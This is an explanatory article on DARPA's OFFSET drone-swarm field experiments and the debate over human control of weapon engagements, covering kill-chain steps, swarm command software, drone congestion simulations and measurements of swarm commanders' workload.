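# DARPA's Experiments with Drone Swarms and Ground Robots, and Who Should Decide When a Weapon Fires

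## How a decision to fire is made

In August 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US defence department's research agency, had two contractors send dozens of drones and ground robots into a mock town on a military base in Washington State. According to DARPA's *Teams Demonstrate Swarm Tactics in Fourth Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2020), the robots had to find and secure simulated items of interest. Printed tags around the town stood for enemies, bombs and other things that troops might meet. One person commanded each contractor's swarm and could not have watched that many machines closely enough to judge everything they came across.

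If such machines were armed, a person or a machine would have to decide whether to fire at each possible enemy they found. Military writers call the use of a weapon against a target an engagement, even when it is simulated in an exercise. Most of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about which parts of an engagement a machine may handle alone, and how much a person must know before consenting. People who favour more autonomy point out that some engagements leave too little time for a person to examine the target. Their opponents hold that a decision to kill requires human judgment even then.

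DARPA does not settle that dispute. The armed services field weapons, and the leadership of the defence department (the Pentagon) sets the policy on autonomy in them. The US government created DARPA after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and Congress gave it $4.3 billion for the 2026 fiscal year. DARPA describes its programs as research up to proof of concept. It says a program manager sets the goal, teams from companies and universities build the technology, and "transition partners" lead its move into use. A successful DARPA demonstration is therefore evidence that something can work under the conditions of the demonstration, but the army or navy may never adopt it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, a briefing for legislators, lists how well the agency hands technology over to the services among the issues that Congress may want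 to consider.

### The steps of an engagement

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides the engagement of a target that nobody planned for into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. The "target" step includes both choosing what to attack and getting permission, and separating the two makes it easier to see who decides. Suppose a drone is flying over a road in wartime, looking for a truck-mounted rocket launcher.

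1. Detect. Something appears that may be a target. An analyst can spot the truck on the video feed, or software can flag every moving vehicle.
2. Identify. The truck has to turn out to be a launcher, on the enemy's side, at a known position. Air Force doctrine asks first whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type it is, then (when possible) what it intends to do. A person can judge this from the picture, or a program can compare the picture with examples of launchers. One of them also has to keep the truck in view, because losing it may mean identifying it all over again.
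3. Select. The launcher is driving with a fuel truck and an escort vehicle. An operator can click on one of the three, or software can rank them and pick.
4. Approve. An officer with the authority to do so checks the choice against the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force), the list of places that nobody may strike, and the likely harm to bystanders. Software can do some of this checking. It could also treat a good enough match as permission, and then no person has approved this particular attack.
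5. Fire. The order reaches the weapon, after a last confirmation that the target is hostile. A person can release the missile and steer it, or the missile can steer itself.
6. Assess. Someone looks at the wreck and decides whether to attack again, or a program compares images from before and after.

Each of these is a separate piece of engineering, and automating one leaves the others where they were. Self-steering missiles are the familiar case: the machine does most of step five while people do the rest. Software can take over a good deal more than that without touching the choice of target. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quoted it in 2022, allowed a weapon to find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to an operator, time the shot and home in, and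 still did not class it as autonomous so long as a person decided which targets to engage. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a think tank in Washington.)

The steps also take very different amounts of time. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives the timings for a strike in Baghdad on 7 April 2003. At about 2 p.m. someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a neighbourhood there. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber turned towards it, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater. A faster aircraft or bomb could have saved at most the last twelve minutes, because the other forty-eight had passed before the bomber changed course. This fits the Air Force's remark that the "target" step, with its checks and permissions, can be the longest of the six. It also explains why people who want quicker engagements are so interested in automating the earlier steps. The case is also a warning to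 them, because the strike took only an hour and still failed. American troops captured Hussein alive that December, so he either was not there or survived the bombs.

Approval does not have to come fourth. For planned targets, detailed work begins about three days before the aircraft fly, and the crews already have permission when they take off. For unplanned targets, Air Force doctrine lets a commander delegate the authority to engage to an aircrew in advance, along with criteria that the crew must see satisfied before releasing a weapon. A person in the cockpit still compares those criteria with what is on the ground. If software is given the same criteria, the approval looks much the same on paper, but nobody is there to notice if the situation has changed.

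### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons usually sort them by the person's role in this sequence. With a human in the loop, a person approves each engagement. With a human on the loop, the weapon engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises engagements once the weapon is active. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article in the online national security law journal Just Security, roughly matches the first category to what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons and the second to its operator-supervised ones.

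The same machine can fit more than one of these labels. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself, and has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". Yet Just Security reports that in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described the operator making the final call on every attack. That puts the operator in the loop, by design and by standing procedure, although the hardware can work without one. Looking at the drone would not show which label applies, because that depends on its settings and the operator's orders, both of which an army can change.

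Weapons that need no person in the loop have existed for decades. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) builds the Harpy, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it picks up an enemy radar and then dives into it. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) dates its unveiling to the early 1990s. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) claims more than forty years of service, which conflicts with that date because it would put the Harpy in the field by the mid-1980s. According to CSIS, in autonomous mode the Harpy stays over a region for up to nine hours, compares the radio emissions it receives with a stored library of enemy radars, and attacks the source of a match. The crew need not know whether there is a radar in the area, and IAI advertises that they can launch the Harpy with no prior intelligence on the target's location.

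None of this requires machine learning, as CSIS points out. A working radar broadcasts a signal, and ordinary software can compare signals. Finding a particular kind of truck in a video, let alone a hostile person, is much harder, so the Harpy's long service is weak evidence that machines can choose well among other kinds of targets. Even with radars, a matching signal does not show who is standing next to the antenna.

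People still choose the area, the time and the contents of the library for a Harpy attack. In an example from Just Security, aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm to destroy it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Just Security finds the Pentagon's definitions unclear on whether the drones may then search the area for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, and says that such a search would arguably break the link with the original human judgment. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the first attack would be responsible if the search led to an unlawful one.

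A report on that attack could truthfully record a human in the loop, since an officer looked at a real formation and approved its destruction. But if there were ten tanks, the officer's one decision left the drones to make ten more, each about a vehicle that no person had examined in its present place. One of them might be a tank from another unit, or one whose crew was trying to surrender. Most people would describe the Harpy's crew as out of the loop, but they also made one decision, about a class of object in a stated area over a stated number of hours. The two cases differ in degree, in how narrowly the person described the targets and how long the permission lasted. The term "in the loop" is therefore not very informative without knowing what the person saw before approving and how many targets the approval covered.

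The term "on the loop" has a similar weakness. It describes a person who can stop an attack in principle, but that person may have four seconds to do it or may be looking at another screen. The term applies equally to someone supervising one slow weapon and someone supervising a hundred fast ones.

### What makes a group of robots a swarm

In DARPA's experiments, a swarm is a large number of robots that coordinate with one another and that a person commands as a group. A hundred drones flown by a hundred remote pilots are not a swarm, because any coordination happens between the pilots. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues built one of the two swarms for Northrop Grumman. Their paper, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), describes the purpose of swarming as going from one soldier per machine to one soldier for 150 or more.

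In a simple drone light show, hundreds of aircraft take off on one command but don't coordinate with each other. Each follows a path that a designer wrote beforehand, and would keep following it even if the drone beside it failed. Chung (2021), in *OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)*, a briefing by the manager of the DARPA program, puts this difference on a scale from scripted behaviour and remote operation at the simple end to flexible collaboration at the complex end.

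In the other contractor's swarm, from Raytheon BBN, the commander can decide that a building needs looking at and leave the smaller decisions to software. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes how this works. The commander orders a tactic, which is a preprogrammed group behaviour such as "surveil building", and may choose which robots carry it out. If the commander names none, a program called the dispatcher assigns the nearest unoccupied drones with the right cameras, four for the walls and a fifth for the roof. Each drone plans its own route and replans if another vehicle is in the way. When a drone's battery runs low, another can take over its task.

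Specialists disagree about whether a group of different kinds of robots counts as a swarm, though the choice of term matters little here. Taranta and colleagues note that "swarm robotics" in the research literature usually means identical robots with behaviour modelled on animals, and that "multi-robot system" would describe their own mix of drones and ground vehicles more accurately. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) excludes mixed groups from its definition of a swarm, but acknowledges that this is a semantic choice.

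How the robots communicate matters more. Raytheon's vehicles communicated through a central base station, so a building or a clump of trees between a robot and the station could cut it off from both the commander and its neighbours. Northrop Grumman's formed a network in which robots also passed messages directly to each other. Taranta and colleagues report that at one earlier exercise, this let robots take on tasks while out of contact with the commander, as long as they could reach other robots. DARPA is still pursuing the idea through a project called DICE, which aims for machines that form teams among themselves for complex missions (Defense One, 2026). Direct communication between robots makes a swarm harder to disrupt, but it also means that robots may keep working when the person who is supposed to be on the loop cannot reach them with an order to stop.

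A commander can delegate much more than the inspection of one building. Brown and Adams describe mission plans that combine many tactics, such as a three-phase plan to gather intelligence, use it to locate a "verified hostile", and then neutralize that hostile. If the swarm commander starts the phases one at a time, he or she can review what the search found before ordering the last phase. If the commander starts the whole plan at once, he or she gives the order to neutralize before anyone has found the hostile, unless the plan requires the robots to wait for confirmation.

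## The OFFSET swarm experiments, 2017 to 2021

The exercise in Washington State was part of DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) program, which began in 2017 and held its last field experiment in 2021. The program was meant to help infantry in cities, where walls block their view, narrow streets limit their movement, and buildings interfere with their radios. According to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarm Systems Integrators Demonstrate Tactics to Conduct Urban Raid* (2020), the agency wanted small units to have swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots to supply the information they lacked.

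DARPA intended the robots to do more than reconnaissance. Its slides list three missions. Isolating a single objective would take 15 to 30 minutes and cover about two city blocks. A raid would take one to two hours and cover four blocks, and seizing key terrain would take four to six hours and cover eight.

DARPA had two companies, which it called integrators, build complete swarms. Raytheon BBN built CCAST (Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics), and Northrop Grumman built RISE (the Rapid Integration Swarming Ecosystem). Taranta and colleagues, who built RISE, consider the two systems similar in most of what they can do. Both divide the work into layers that DARPA set at the start. A tactic directs a group, a "primitive" is something that one robot does, such as driving to a point, and algorithms run the robot's sensors and motors. Apart from their radio networks, the systems differ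 mainly in how a person gives orders. Raytheon's commander pointed and clicked in virtual reality, while Northrop Grumman's team drew symbols on a map.

Both companies used fairly cheap commercial robots because DARPA wanted so many. Raytheon's cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. According to Brown and Adams, the sensors and onboard computers at that price were too weak for the drones to detect and dodge obstacles quickly, so outdoors they relied on GPS, which could be wrong by up to five metres. These limitations caused much of what went wrong later.

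Universities and smaller companies took part through short projects that DARPA called sprints. DARPA's *Teams Test Swarm Autonomy in Second Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2019) lists the themes of the five core sprints as tactics, autonomy, teaming between people and swarms, virtual environments and physical testbeds. DARPA later added artificial intelligence as a sixth theme. In one round, the groups had about six months to develop a project and demonstrate it at the next field experiment. One practical result was a program by the company SoarTech for searching the inside of a building, which stationed a few ground robots as radio relays to keep the others in contact. Other sprints explored equipment that doesn't exist yet. The Michigan Tech Research Institute and SoarTech simulated a sensor that sees through walls. At the Washington exercise, real drones flew around real buildings while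 software simulated the floor plans and soldiers that such a sensor might have detected.

### Six experiments, numbered from zero

| Experiment | Date | Site | Robots | Mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FX-0 | March 2018 | Fire department training site, Randall's Island, New York | Not stated | Indoor test of software and rehearsal |
| FX-1 | October 2018 | Camp Roberts, California | Not stated | First outdoor test of the swarm software and command interface |
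| FX-2 | June 2019 | Fort Benning, Georgia | Air and ground robots | Isolate a mock city hall, then find and secure an object inside; runs of up to 30 minutes |
| FX-3 | December 2019 | Camp Shelby, Mississippi | Air and ground robots | Urban raid to find items hidden in buildings |
| FX-4 | August 2020 | Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington | Dozens of drones and ground robots | Multi-stage search for simulated items, which the swarm then had to secure |
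| FX-5 | Did not take place | – | – | – |
| FX-6 | November 2021 | Fort Campbell, on the Kentucky–Tennessee border | More than 300 from both teams | Assault on a town to find a biological weapon |

DARPA held six experiments, numbered zero through six without FX-5, which COVID-19 prevented. In 2019, DARPA called Fort Benning the second of six scheduled tests, a count that left out New York. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) also counts six, but includes New York.

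The date of FX-4 is also uncertain. Taranta and colleagues put it in June 2020, but a Navy photograph of an engineer repairing a camera drone at the base is dated August. The photograph appears in *NIWC Pacific's swarming experimentation aims to advance autonomous warfare* (2021), from DVIDS, the US military's media service. FX-4 may originally have been planned for June.

### From an order to a robot's movements

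A test team from the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific wrote the program's scenarios, in which an enemy force had typically taken a town and hidden valuable targets there behind various defences. In the November 2021 scenario at Fort Campbell, the swarm had to find a "weaponized contagion" being developed in the town's buildings, while friendly troops held the southern edge of town. The swarm had to scout first, then fight its way to the main targets and isolate them, raid the buildings and take the important ground.

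Northrop Grumman's team had about an hour to prepare each run. It split the swarm commander's job between two people on a rooftop. The commander decided what the swarm should do, and an operator entered the orders on a laptop. To have an area searched from above, the operator outlined it on a map of the town and then drew a circle, the symbol for an overhead scan. The software applied the scan to the closest outline. The operator could set the altitude and the number of drones or keep the defaults, and could also link tactics so that each began when the previous one had succeeded. If a tactic failed, the ones linked to it failed too, unless the operator had built in an alternative.

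Taranta and colleagues describe one opening plan that took only nine tactics. Three fixed-wing aircraft scanned the town first. A minute later quadcopters began scanning three smaller zones, and a minute after that ground robots set off north along routes the operator had drawn. The nine tactics sent out every available robot. The computer's model of the town lacked some of the trees, so the operator had to mark them by hand as places to avoid.

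An automated auction determined which drone went where. The program behind the overhead scan cut each zone into pieces and announced a job for each piece over the radio. Every robot replied with a bid, a number calculated from its distance to the job, its battery, its condition and a few other factors. A central program compared the bids and assigned the jobs. One of the sprint teams had already demonstrated a version in which the robots ran the auctions among themselves. Northrop Grumman preferred the central version because it gave people more control over the swarm, made it clear which robots would take which jobs, and used less radio time.

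Once assigned a task, a drone planned its own flight and steered around obstacles. Whatever else it was doing, it used its cameras to search for the printed tags that represented enemies and other objects. When it read a tag, it alerted the other robots, and a military symbol appeared on the commander's map, with a red sphere around it if the tag represented a threat. Within an engagement, people chose where to search, software detected the tags, and the commander then decided what to do next.

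There is a better record of what happened when Raytheon's swarm lost robots. Brown and Adams reconstruct the swarm's first hour on 16 November, at the same site. The team had laid out 81 drones and 10 ground robots. The swarm commander launched a prepared plan of eight orders, each covering several buildings. Seventy-four machines went out during the shift, many more than once. The Navy team had packed the town with simulated enemies and bombs, which disabled any robot that came too close. Disabled drones flew back and landed by themselves. After 15 minutes, most of the drones that had set out were back because an enemy had disabled them, their batteries were low or they had finished their tasks.

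Software handled small disruptions such as blocked routes, but people had to step in to recover from the large one. A "mobile medic" revived the disabled machines, team members changed the batteries by hand, and the commander spent the next fifteen minutes ordering as many drones as possible back into the air. The second phase of the plan began 54 minutes into the shift. In a real battle the machines would have been wrecked and the medic could not have revived them, so this run is poor evidence of how a swarm would cope with permanently losing much of its strength.

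### Who decided to attack in August 2020

Nine months after the exercise at Lewis-McChord, Will Knight described it in the Wired article *The Pentagon Inches Toward Letting AI Control Weapons* (2021). By his account, the robots carried radio transmitters in place of weapons. They had instructions to find enemy fighters hiding among the buildings and eliminate them when necessary, and they used algorithms to plan how to achieve this overall objective. Some surrounded buildings while others made surveillance sweeps. Simulated explosives destroyed a few robots. Others found beacons that represented enemy fighters and chose to attack.

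DARPA's own release, which Microwave Journal reprinted, describes finding and securing items but no attacks. It also gives people a larger role. Swarm commanders chose their approach based on what their machines could do, and after each run the test team analysed the data so that they could try a new strategy in the next. Northrop Grumman also used "secure" as the name for the order to neutralize a threat, which makes the two accounts easier to reconcile.

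The mock town, which the Army calls Leschi Town, had realistic buildings, but props stood in for the enemies. It is about 800 metres long and 250 wide, with 50 buildings of up to five storeys, street signs, drainage ditches and a playground. Taranta and colleagues describe the props as they were at Fort Campbell, fifteen months later. The printed tags were patterns of black and white squares similar to QR codes, and some had a small computer with a Bluetooth radio beside them. Each tag had a smaller one nested inside it. From a distance, a robot could read only the outer pattern, which gave a general class such as "person". From closer up, it could also read the inner one, which showed whether the person was hostile, friendly or harmless. There were 1,901 tags, all but 26 of them static, and 136 of the small computers.

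The robots' weapons were Bluetooth emitters too. Each emitter represented a payload, which could be an anti-personnel weapon, covering fire, electronic warfare equipment or a device for making misleading sounds. The payload determined which beacons the robot could affect. To attack, a robot with the right imaginary payload moved close enough to a beacon for the two to exchange signals.

This was a reasonable way to test whether dozens of machines could find their way around a town and share out the work. But it left out identifying the target, which is probably the hardest part of an engagement. The robots read a tag to learn whether someone was a fighter, instead of judging from his appearance or behaviour. They might fail to read a tag, but they could not mistake a resident carrying a shovel for a man with a rifle, and they did not have to recognise when someone was surrendering. Northrop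 Grumman used image recognition software at times during the program, but Taranta and colleagues say that in the field experiments the robots' information came mainly from tags. Since nobody fired a live weapon, the exercises also could not measure how accurately an armed robot would shoot or whom else it would hit.

The electronic warfare was also virtual. According to DARPA, so were the deceptive sounds in the last experiment, which Michigan Tech researchers designed to make an enemy hear a firefight where there was none. The swarm was meant to use both against its enemy. The radio trouble that the two teams describe came from buildings, trees and their own heavy radio traffic. A real enemy would presumably also try to jam the swarm's radios and GPS.

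It is harder to establish what it meant for a robot to choose to attack. In RISE, an operator could start an attack by drawing the "secure" symbol on the map, which sent the swarm to neutralize the threat nearest to the drawing. A person selected the target in that case, although the software had to infer which of several threats the operator meant. The design also allowed a robot to act without an order. In Taranta and colleagues' example, a robot travelling to some point recognizes an immediate danger that it cannot escape, interrupts its journey and engages the threat without any operator involvement.

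That example explains how the layers of software fit together rather than reporting an event from August 2020. Other details suggest that the robots had some discretion. A program on each robot dealt with the objects it came across, and the robots did most of the work of reading outer and inner tags by themselves. All this makes Knight's account credible, but it does not show how many of the August attacks were started by robots rather than people, because Taranta and colleagues report detailed results only for Fort Campbell, and Brown and Adams use the Washington town only for simulations.

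An arrangement between these two may have been common. Suppose a commander ordered part of the swarm to secure a building, and the robots neutralized each hostile tag they found there. Knight could fairly write that the robots had chosen to attack, but the commander could also fairly claim to have ordered it, even though the commander had seen none of the targets. Whether an armed version would count as an autonomous weapon depends on the Pentagon's definitions.

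Timothy Chung, who managed OFFSET for DARPA, told Knight that he had designed the exercises to explore when a person should make decisions for the machines and when not. People may react too slowly and get in the way when attacks come from several sides at once, and Chung said that the systems can then do better if nobody intervenes. This is obviously right for some decisions, such as how to keep two drones from colliding, which cannot wait for a commander to notice the danger. Showing that it is also right for decisions about whom to attack would require comparing runs in which a person approved every engagement with runs in which nobody did, and counting the mistakes in each. Neither team's paper makes this comparison. It would not have been very informative anyway, because the enemies were labelled and the machines could hardly have picked the wrong person.

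Chung still wanted some people involved. The Army article *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* (Steinquest, 2021) quotes him as wanting to avoid hundreds of soldiers "running around with joysticks in their hands" and preferring "a single operator working alongside a swarm commander". This is mainly an argument about staffing. Someone could accept it and still want the commander to approve each attack, as long as there are few enough attacks to review.

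### Drones in each other's way

In practice, Raytheon's commander intervened frequently, often to free stuck drones. Brown and Adams studied this problem. DARPA had deliberately made it worse by limiting the space and time for launching the swarm, to push the teams to solve the logistics.

With GPS errors of up to five metres, machines that started side by side could easily collide, so the Raytheon team wanted at least two metres between drones, four between a drone and a ground robot, and six between ground robots. The last experiment was also originally planned for Leschi Town, with a launch area on a stretch of road 170 metres long and 7.5 metres wide. With that spacing, the road had room for 130 machines, but the team was planning for 240. The area first proposed at Fort Campbell had room for 206.

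The researchers therefore simulated closer spacings and launches in several waves. In each mission, 60 drones set out to inspect twelve buildings. The researchers varied the distance between drones from two to five metres and the number of waves from one to six, and ran every combination 20 times, for a total of 800 runs for each town. They counted a drone as blocked when it could find no clear path. A blocked drone hovered and kept searching, which wasted battery power, and the real drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on a charge.

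Most of the blockages happened around the launch area, soon after a wave had taken off. Wider spacing reduced the total time that drones spent blocked. So did launching a second wave 90 seconds after the first, but adding more waves did not always help. For one set of buildings in Leschi Town, four or six waves caused more blockages than two or three, while another set did not have this problem. In the best case for the first set, with five metres between drones and two waves, no new blockages occurred after the sixth minute. In the worst case, with two metres and a single wave, new blockages continued for 18 minutes, and the congestion kept many drones from getting out into the town. The team also tried a hexagonal layout at Fort Campbell, which took up less ground but made congestion worse.

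Brown and Adams found that the number of blockages was a misleading measure of congestion because it was often lowest when congestion was worst. A drone stuck for ten minutes counts as one blockage, while a drone that gets free can run into several short ones on its route. They consider total time blocked more reliable.

They then compared the simulation with the real shift of 16 November. In the first hour of that shift, 241 blockages lasted a minute or less, including 195 of under 30 seconds, and very few lasted longer. When they simulated the same plan, the distribution of durations was almost identical (a correlation of 0.996), and the timing of the blockages was fairly close (0.82). The match was poorer at one heavily defended building, where the simulation predicted a jam that never occurred. During the real shift, simulated enemies had put the drones out of action before they could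 crowd around the building, but the computer model didn't include enemies.

This comparison is the closest thing in the two papers to a test of whether a swarm does better alone, but it is inconclusive. In the real shift, the commander gave stuck drones a "nudge" to a slightly different altitude, or stopped their task and gave them another. New blockages became rarer during this time, but they might have done so anyway because many drones were dropping out. The simulated version left out both the commander's extra orders and the enemies, so it is impossible to tell which made the difference.

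### What the last experiment achieved

DARPA says more than 300 robots from both teams took part in combined operations at Fort Campbell, but the teams' own figures add up to 457, with 274 from Northrop Grumman and 183 from Raytheon. Northrop Grumman had at most 174 in use at one time. DARPA may have counted only the robots in the joint runs, though it does not explain its count. Raytheon's plans also mixed real robots with virtual ones, which looked the same on the commander's display but did not block anyone's path.

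Northrop Grumman's 174 vehicles (84 aircraft and 90 ground robots) are the most that either paper reports under one operator. That exceeded the company's own requirement of 150 but fell short of the program's target of 250. Taranta and colleagues say the technology could have handled 250, but logistics kept them from reaching that number in any of the field experiments. Raytheon had also planned to bring 250 and attributes its shortfall to circumstances outside its control.

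Northrop Grumman's swarm, one of two at OFFSET's final test, was good at reconnaissance. In one run with 100 robots, it found about 600 tagged objects in roughly the first 20 minutes. It also kept going for the full three and a half hours allowed for each run. But its ground robots could not steer accurately enough to get through a doorway, so the team took part mainly in the scouting phase. Errors in the robots' sensors and positioning often stopped the swarm from breaking into buildings and meant it could seldom carry out an attack, even though the targets were only printed tags.

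These failures also complicate the claim that one person had commanded 174 robots. Taranta and colleagues report that robots sometimes stood idle because hardware faults or a lack of automation left the operator with no useful orders to give. They expect that with more capable robots, the operator would have used more tactics, particularly for assaults, and had more to think about. The operator, who worked at a laptop, also had support from a commander, an engineer who monitored the robots' condition, a field officer and eight or nine helpers outdoors. An Army training official told Steinquest that a single soldier with a fully developed swarm could scout a site that would otherwise require a company or more. His estimate does not include the people needed to launch, repair and recharge the swarm.

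Neither paper gives a figure for the losses. Taranta and colleagues mention "occasional vehicle collisions" and repairs on site, and Brown and Adams say only that simulated enemies disabled a very large number of drones on 16 November. The next day, wind gusts of up to 29 miles per hour also caused hardware trouble and disrupted Raytheon's operations.

The radio network had improved greatly by then. At the early experiments Northrop Grumman used ordinary Wi-Fi, and its robots lost contact in dead zones among the concrete buildings. When it switched to a network in which robots relay each other's messages, its standard messaging software broke down beyond a few tens of machines, and the team had to write its own. The team also kept a separate emergency channel on which the operator could order every drone to land immediately and shut down. This partly solves the problem of halting a swarm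 whose normal network has failed. But Taranta and colleagues mention this emergency stop only for the drones, and it stops all of them, so a commander could not use it to call off one attack and continue the mission.

After Fort Campbell, Chung told DARPA's press office that the swarm capabilities were "rapidly nearing availability for future operations". Until then, engineers had commanded the swarms. All of Northrop Grumman's crew were experts on its software, and most had been at earlier experiments. DARPA planned to hand the controls to a soldier for the first time at an Army trial at Fort Benning in February 2022, and to ask that soldier how ready the technology was.

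## How many robots one person can supervise

At Fort Campbell, researchers on Raytheon's team also put sensors on the swarm commanders to find out whether the job was too much for one person. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. They studied two commanders over twelve shifts, eight in the mock town and four in a hotel conference room on a rainy day, with simulated robots only.

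The hundred robots in the title include simulated ones. In the measured shifts, a commander working alone never had more than 93 real machines in operation. The plan for 17 November called for 118, but the radio network kept failing and the team later restarted with 81. Only the last measured shift had more than 100 real machines, with both commanders sharing 140. *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, a news item from Adams's university, Oregon State, mentions up to 250 vehicles deployed at once. That presumably includes simulated robots, because the team had only 183 real ones at Fort Campbell.

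### How the researchers estimated workload

Each commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, variation in the time between heartbeats, breathing and posture. A microphone recorded the speed, volume and pitch of the commander's speech, and a meter on the table measured noise. The researchers' software treats workload as the sum of five components: cognitive, auditory, speech, physical and visual. For each of the first four, a neural network turned thirty seconds of sensor readings into a score. Every five seconds the software combined the scores into one estimate. An estimate of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less counted as underload, which also tends to make people perform worse.

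The researchers could not measure the visual component, because the commanders' virtual reality headset had no eye tracker and left no room for one. They used an average value from a computer model of another task instead, and did the same for speech when the microphone data were missing. The calculation was:

workload = 100 × (score from the measured components + average values for the missing ones) / 70.4

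The highest overall workload in that model is 70.4, and the result is scaled to run from 0 to 100. Because the visual value never changed, the estimate could not rise when a commander had too much to look at. This is a serious gap, because one of the two commanders rated visual work as the largest part of the load. The constant value also kept the estimate from falling far, which may partly explain why no estimate reached the underload range.

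The neural networks came from an earlier laboratory experiment in which people supervised a single simulated aircraft. The threshold of 60 also came from earlier work. Adams and colleagues did not test whether a swarm commander starts making more mistakes at 60, so "overload" in their results means a high score, not an observed failure. The noise meter also broke down in every shift. In the five shifts where it worked for a while, good readings made up only 22 percent of the data, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values around the average.

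About every ten minutes, an experimenter checked the software's estimates by asking the commander to rate each component of workload, along with stress and fatigue, from 1 to 7. Converted to a 100-point scale, the commanders' ratings of their overall workload averaged 33, while the software's estimates averaged 47.

### Thirty-one minutes above the threshold

The table calls the commanders A and B. The last column gives the share of each shift's usable estimates that reached 60.

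| Shift (November 2021) | Commander | Real robots | Simulated robots | Average estimate | Highest estimate | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 1 p.m. | A | 0 | 80 | 45 | 62 | 0.9% |
| 11th, 3 p.m. | A | 0 | 26 | 52 | 67 | 9.5% |
| 11th, 4:30 p.m. | B | 0 | 26 | 48 | 59 | 0 |
| 11th, 6 p.m. | A | 0 | 17, later 93 | 44 | 54 | 0 |
| 12th, 8:30 a.m. | B | 55 | 25 | 49 | 65 | 3.3% |
| 13th, 2:30 p.m. | A | 74 | 20 | 44 | 64 | 2.2% |
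| 14th, 8 a.m. | A | 93 | Up to 118 | 43 | 64 | 0.5% |
| 16th, 10 a.m. | B | 91 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 7.7% |
| 17th, noon | B | 81 (118 planned) | Up to 125 | 50 | 70 | 6.1% |
| 17th, 2 p.m. | A | 31 | 0 | 42 | 55 | 0 |
| 18th, 10 a.m. | B | 27 | 0 | 48 | 64 | 2.3% |
| 18th, 1:30 p.m. | A (B also commanding) | 140 | 50 | 42 | 58 | 0 |

Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 percent) reached the overload threshold. Adams and colleagues report 3.2 percent, but they seem to have divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. At five seconds per estimate, the commanders were overloaded for about 31 minutes out of roughly 17 hours.

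The paper's abstract, however, says that workload crossed the threshold "frequently", and Adams told Oregon State University that this happened "just for a few minutes at a time". Both descriptions are compatible with the 3 percent, because overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts, often in short bursts as the estimate fluctuated around 60. The three longest spells the paper describes lasted four and a quarter minutes, a little over three and a half, and a little over two. Together they make up ten of the 31 minutes.

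The 3 percent figure probably understates how often a commander would be overloaded in a fight, because the shifts included long waits for batteries, restarts and repairs. On 16 November, the team tried to keep as many robots as possible moving during the first 35 minutes, while official visitors watched. In that period, 16 percent of commander B's estimates were in the overload range, compared with less than 5 percent after the visitors left.

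The number of robots does not explain the differences between shifts. The highest share of overload came in the hotel, with 26 simulated robots, and there was none in the shift with 140 real ones. In the 140-robot shift, however, the researchers measured only commander A, while B was responsible for launching the mission plan. Commander B was overloaded for more of the time overall (4.8 percent against 1.7) but also had the two most difficult shifts. With only two commanders, researchers cannot separate the effect of the person from the effect of the day.

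### What was happening at the peaks

Adams and colleagues describe three shifts minute by minute. On 16 November, the peaks in workload mostly came when the commander had decisions to make. In the first five minutes, commander B was working out orders to free blocked drones and get more of them into the air. The highest workload estimate in the study, 70, came at 10:07, when B was trying to find out which drones were still stuck over the launch area and whether the ones flying back had finished their tasks or run into simulated enemies. Another spell of overload, between 10:20 and 10:25, followed a minute in which B issued fourteen tactics. The longest spell that day began at 10:43, as B tried to count how many robots still worked and how many needed new batteries.

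Workload generally rose while the commander was deciding what to order, before issuing the orders. These decisions were about moving robots. If a swarm were armed and needed a person's approval for every engagement, many of the requests would probably arrive in those same minutes, because contact with the enemy produces targets and also disables robots. On 16 November, simulated enemies had disabled many of the robots that B was trying to account for. Nobody asked B to judge a target at 10:43, so the study can't show how well B would have done it.

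The peaks on 17 November had more to do with faulty equipment. Radio failures had forced the team to restart its software, and the longest overload of the study came at 12:44, while B was trying to issue orders that did not go through. Less than an hour later, drones began to fall from the sky in high winds. Teammates asked B to bring down the others of that type, but B could not order them to return until their position data came back. More mature equipment might prevent much of this, though a real enemy would presumably try to cause some of it.

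It is also unclear how much of a high estimate was due to stress rather than work. Stress raises heart rate and breathing, which the software partly counts as physical effort. At 10:43 on 16 November it gave Commander B a physical workload of 63, although B was only standing in a room and moving two hand controllers. Adams and colleagues think that stress and fatigue inflated this score. Their estimates of cognitive workload seem to have been less sensitive to stress, so the peaks still have some meaning. Commander A remembered being too overloaded to perform well and described feeling "red lined" at times, while Commander B did not remember ever being that overloaded.

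### Why one person could do it at all

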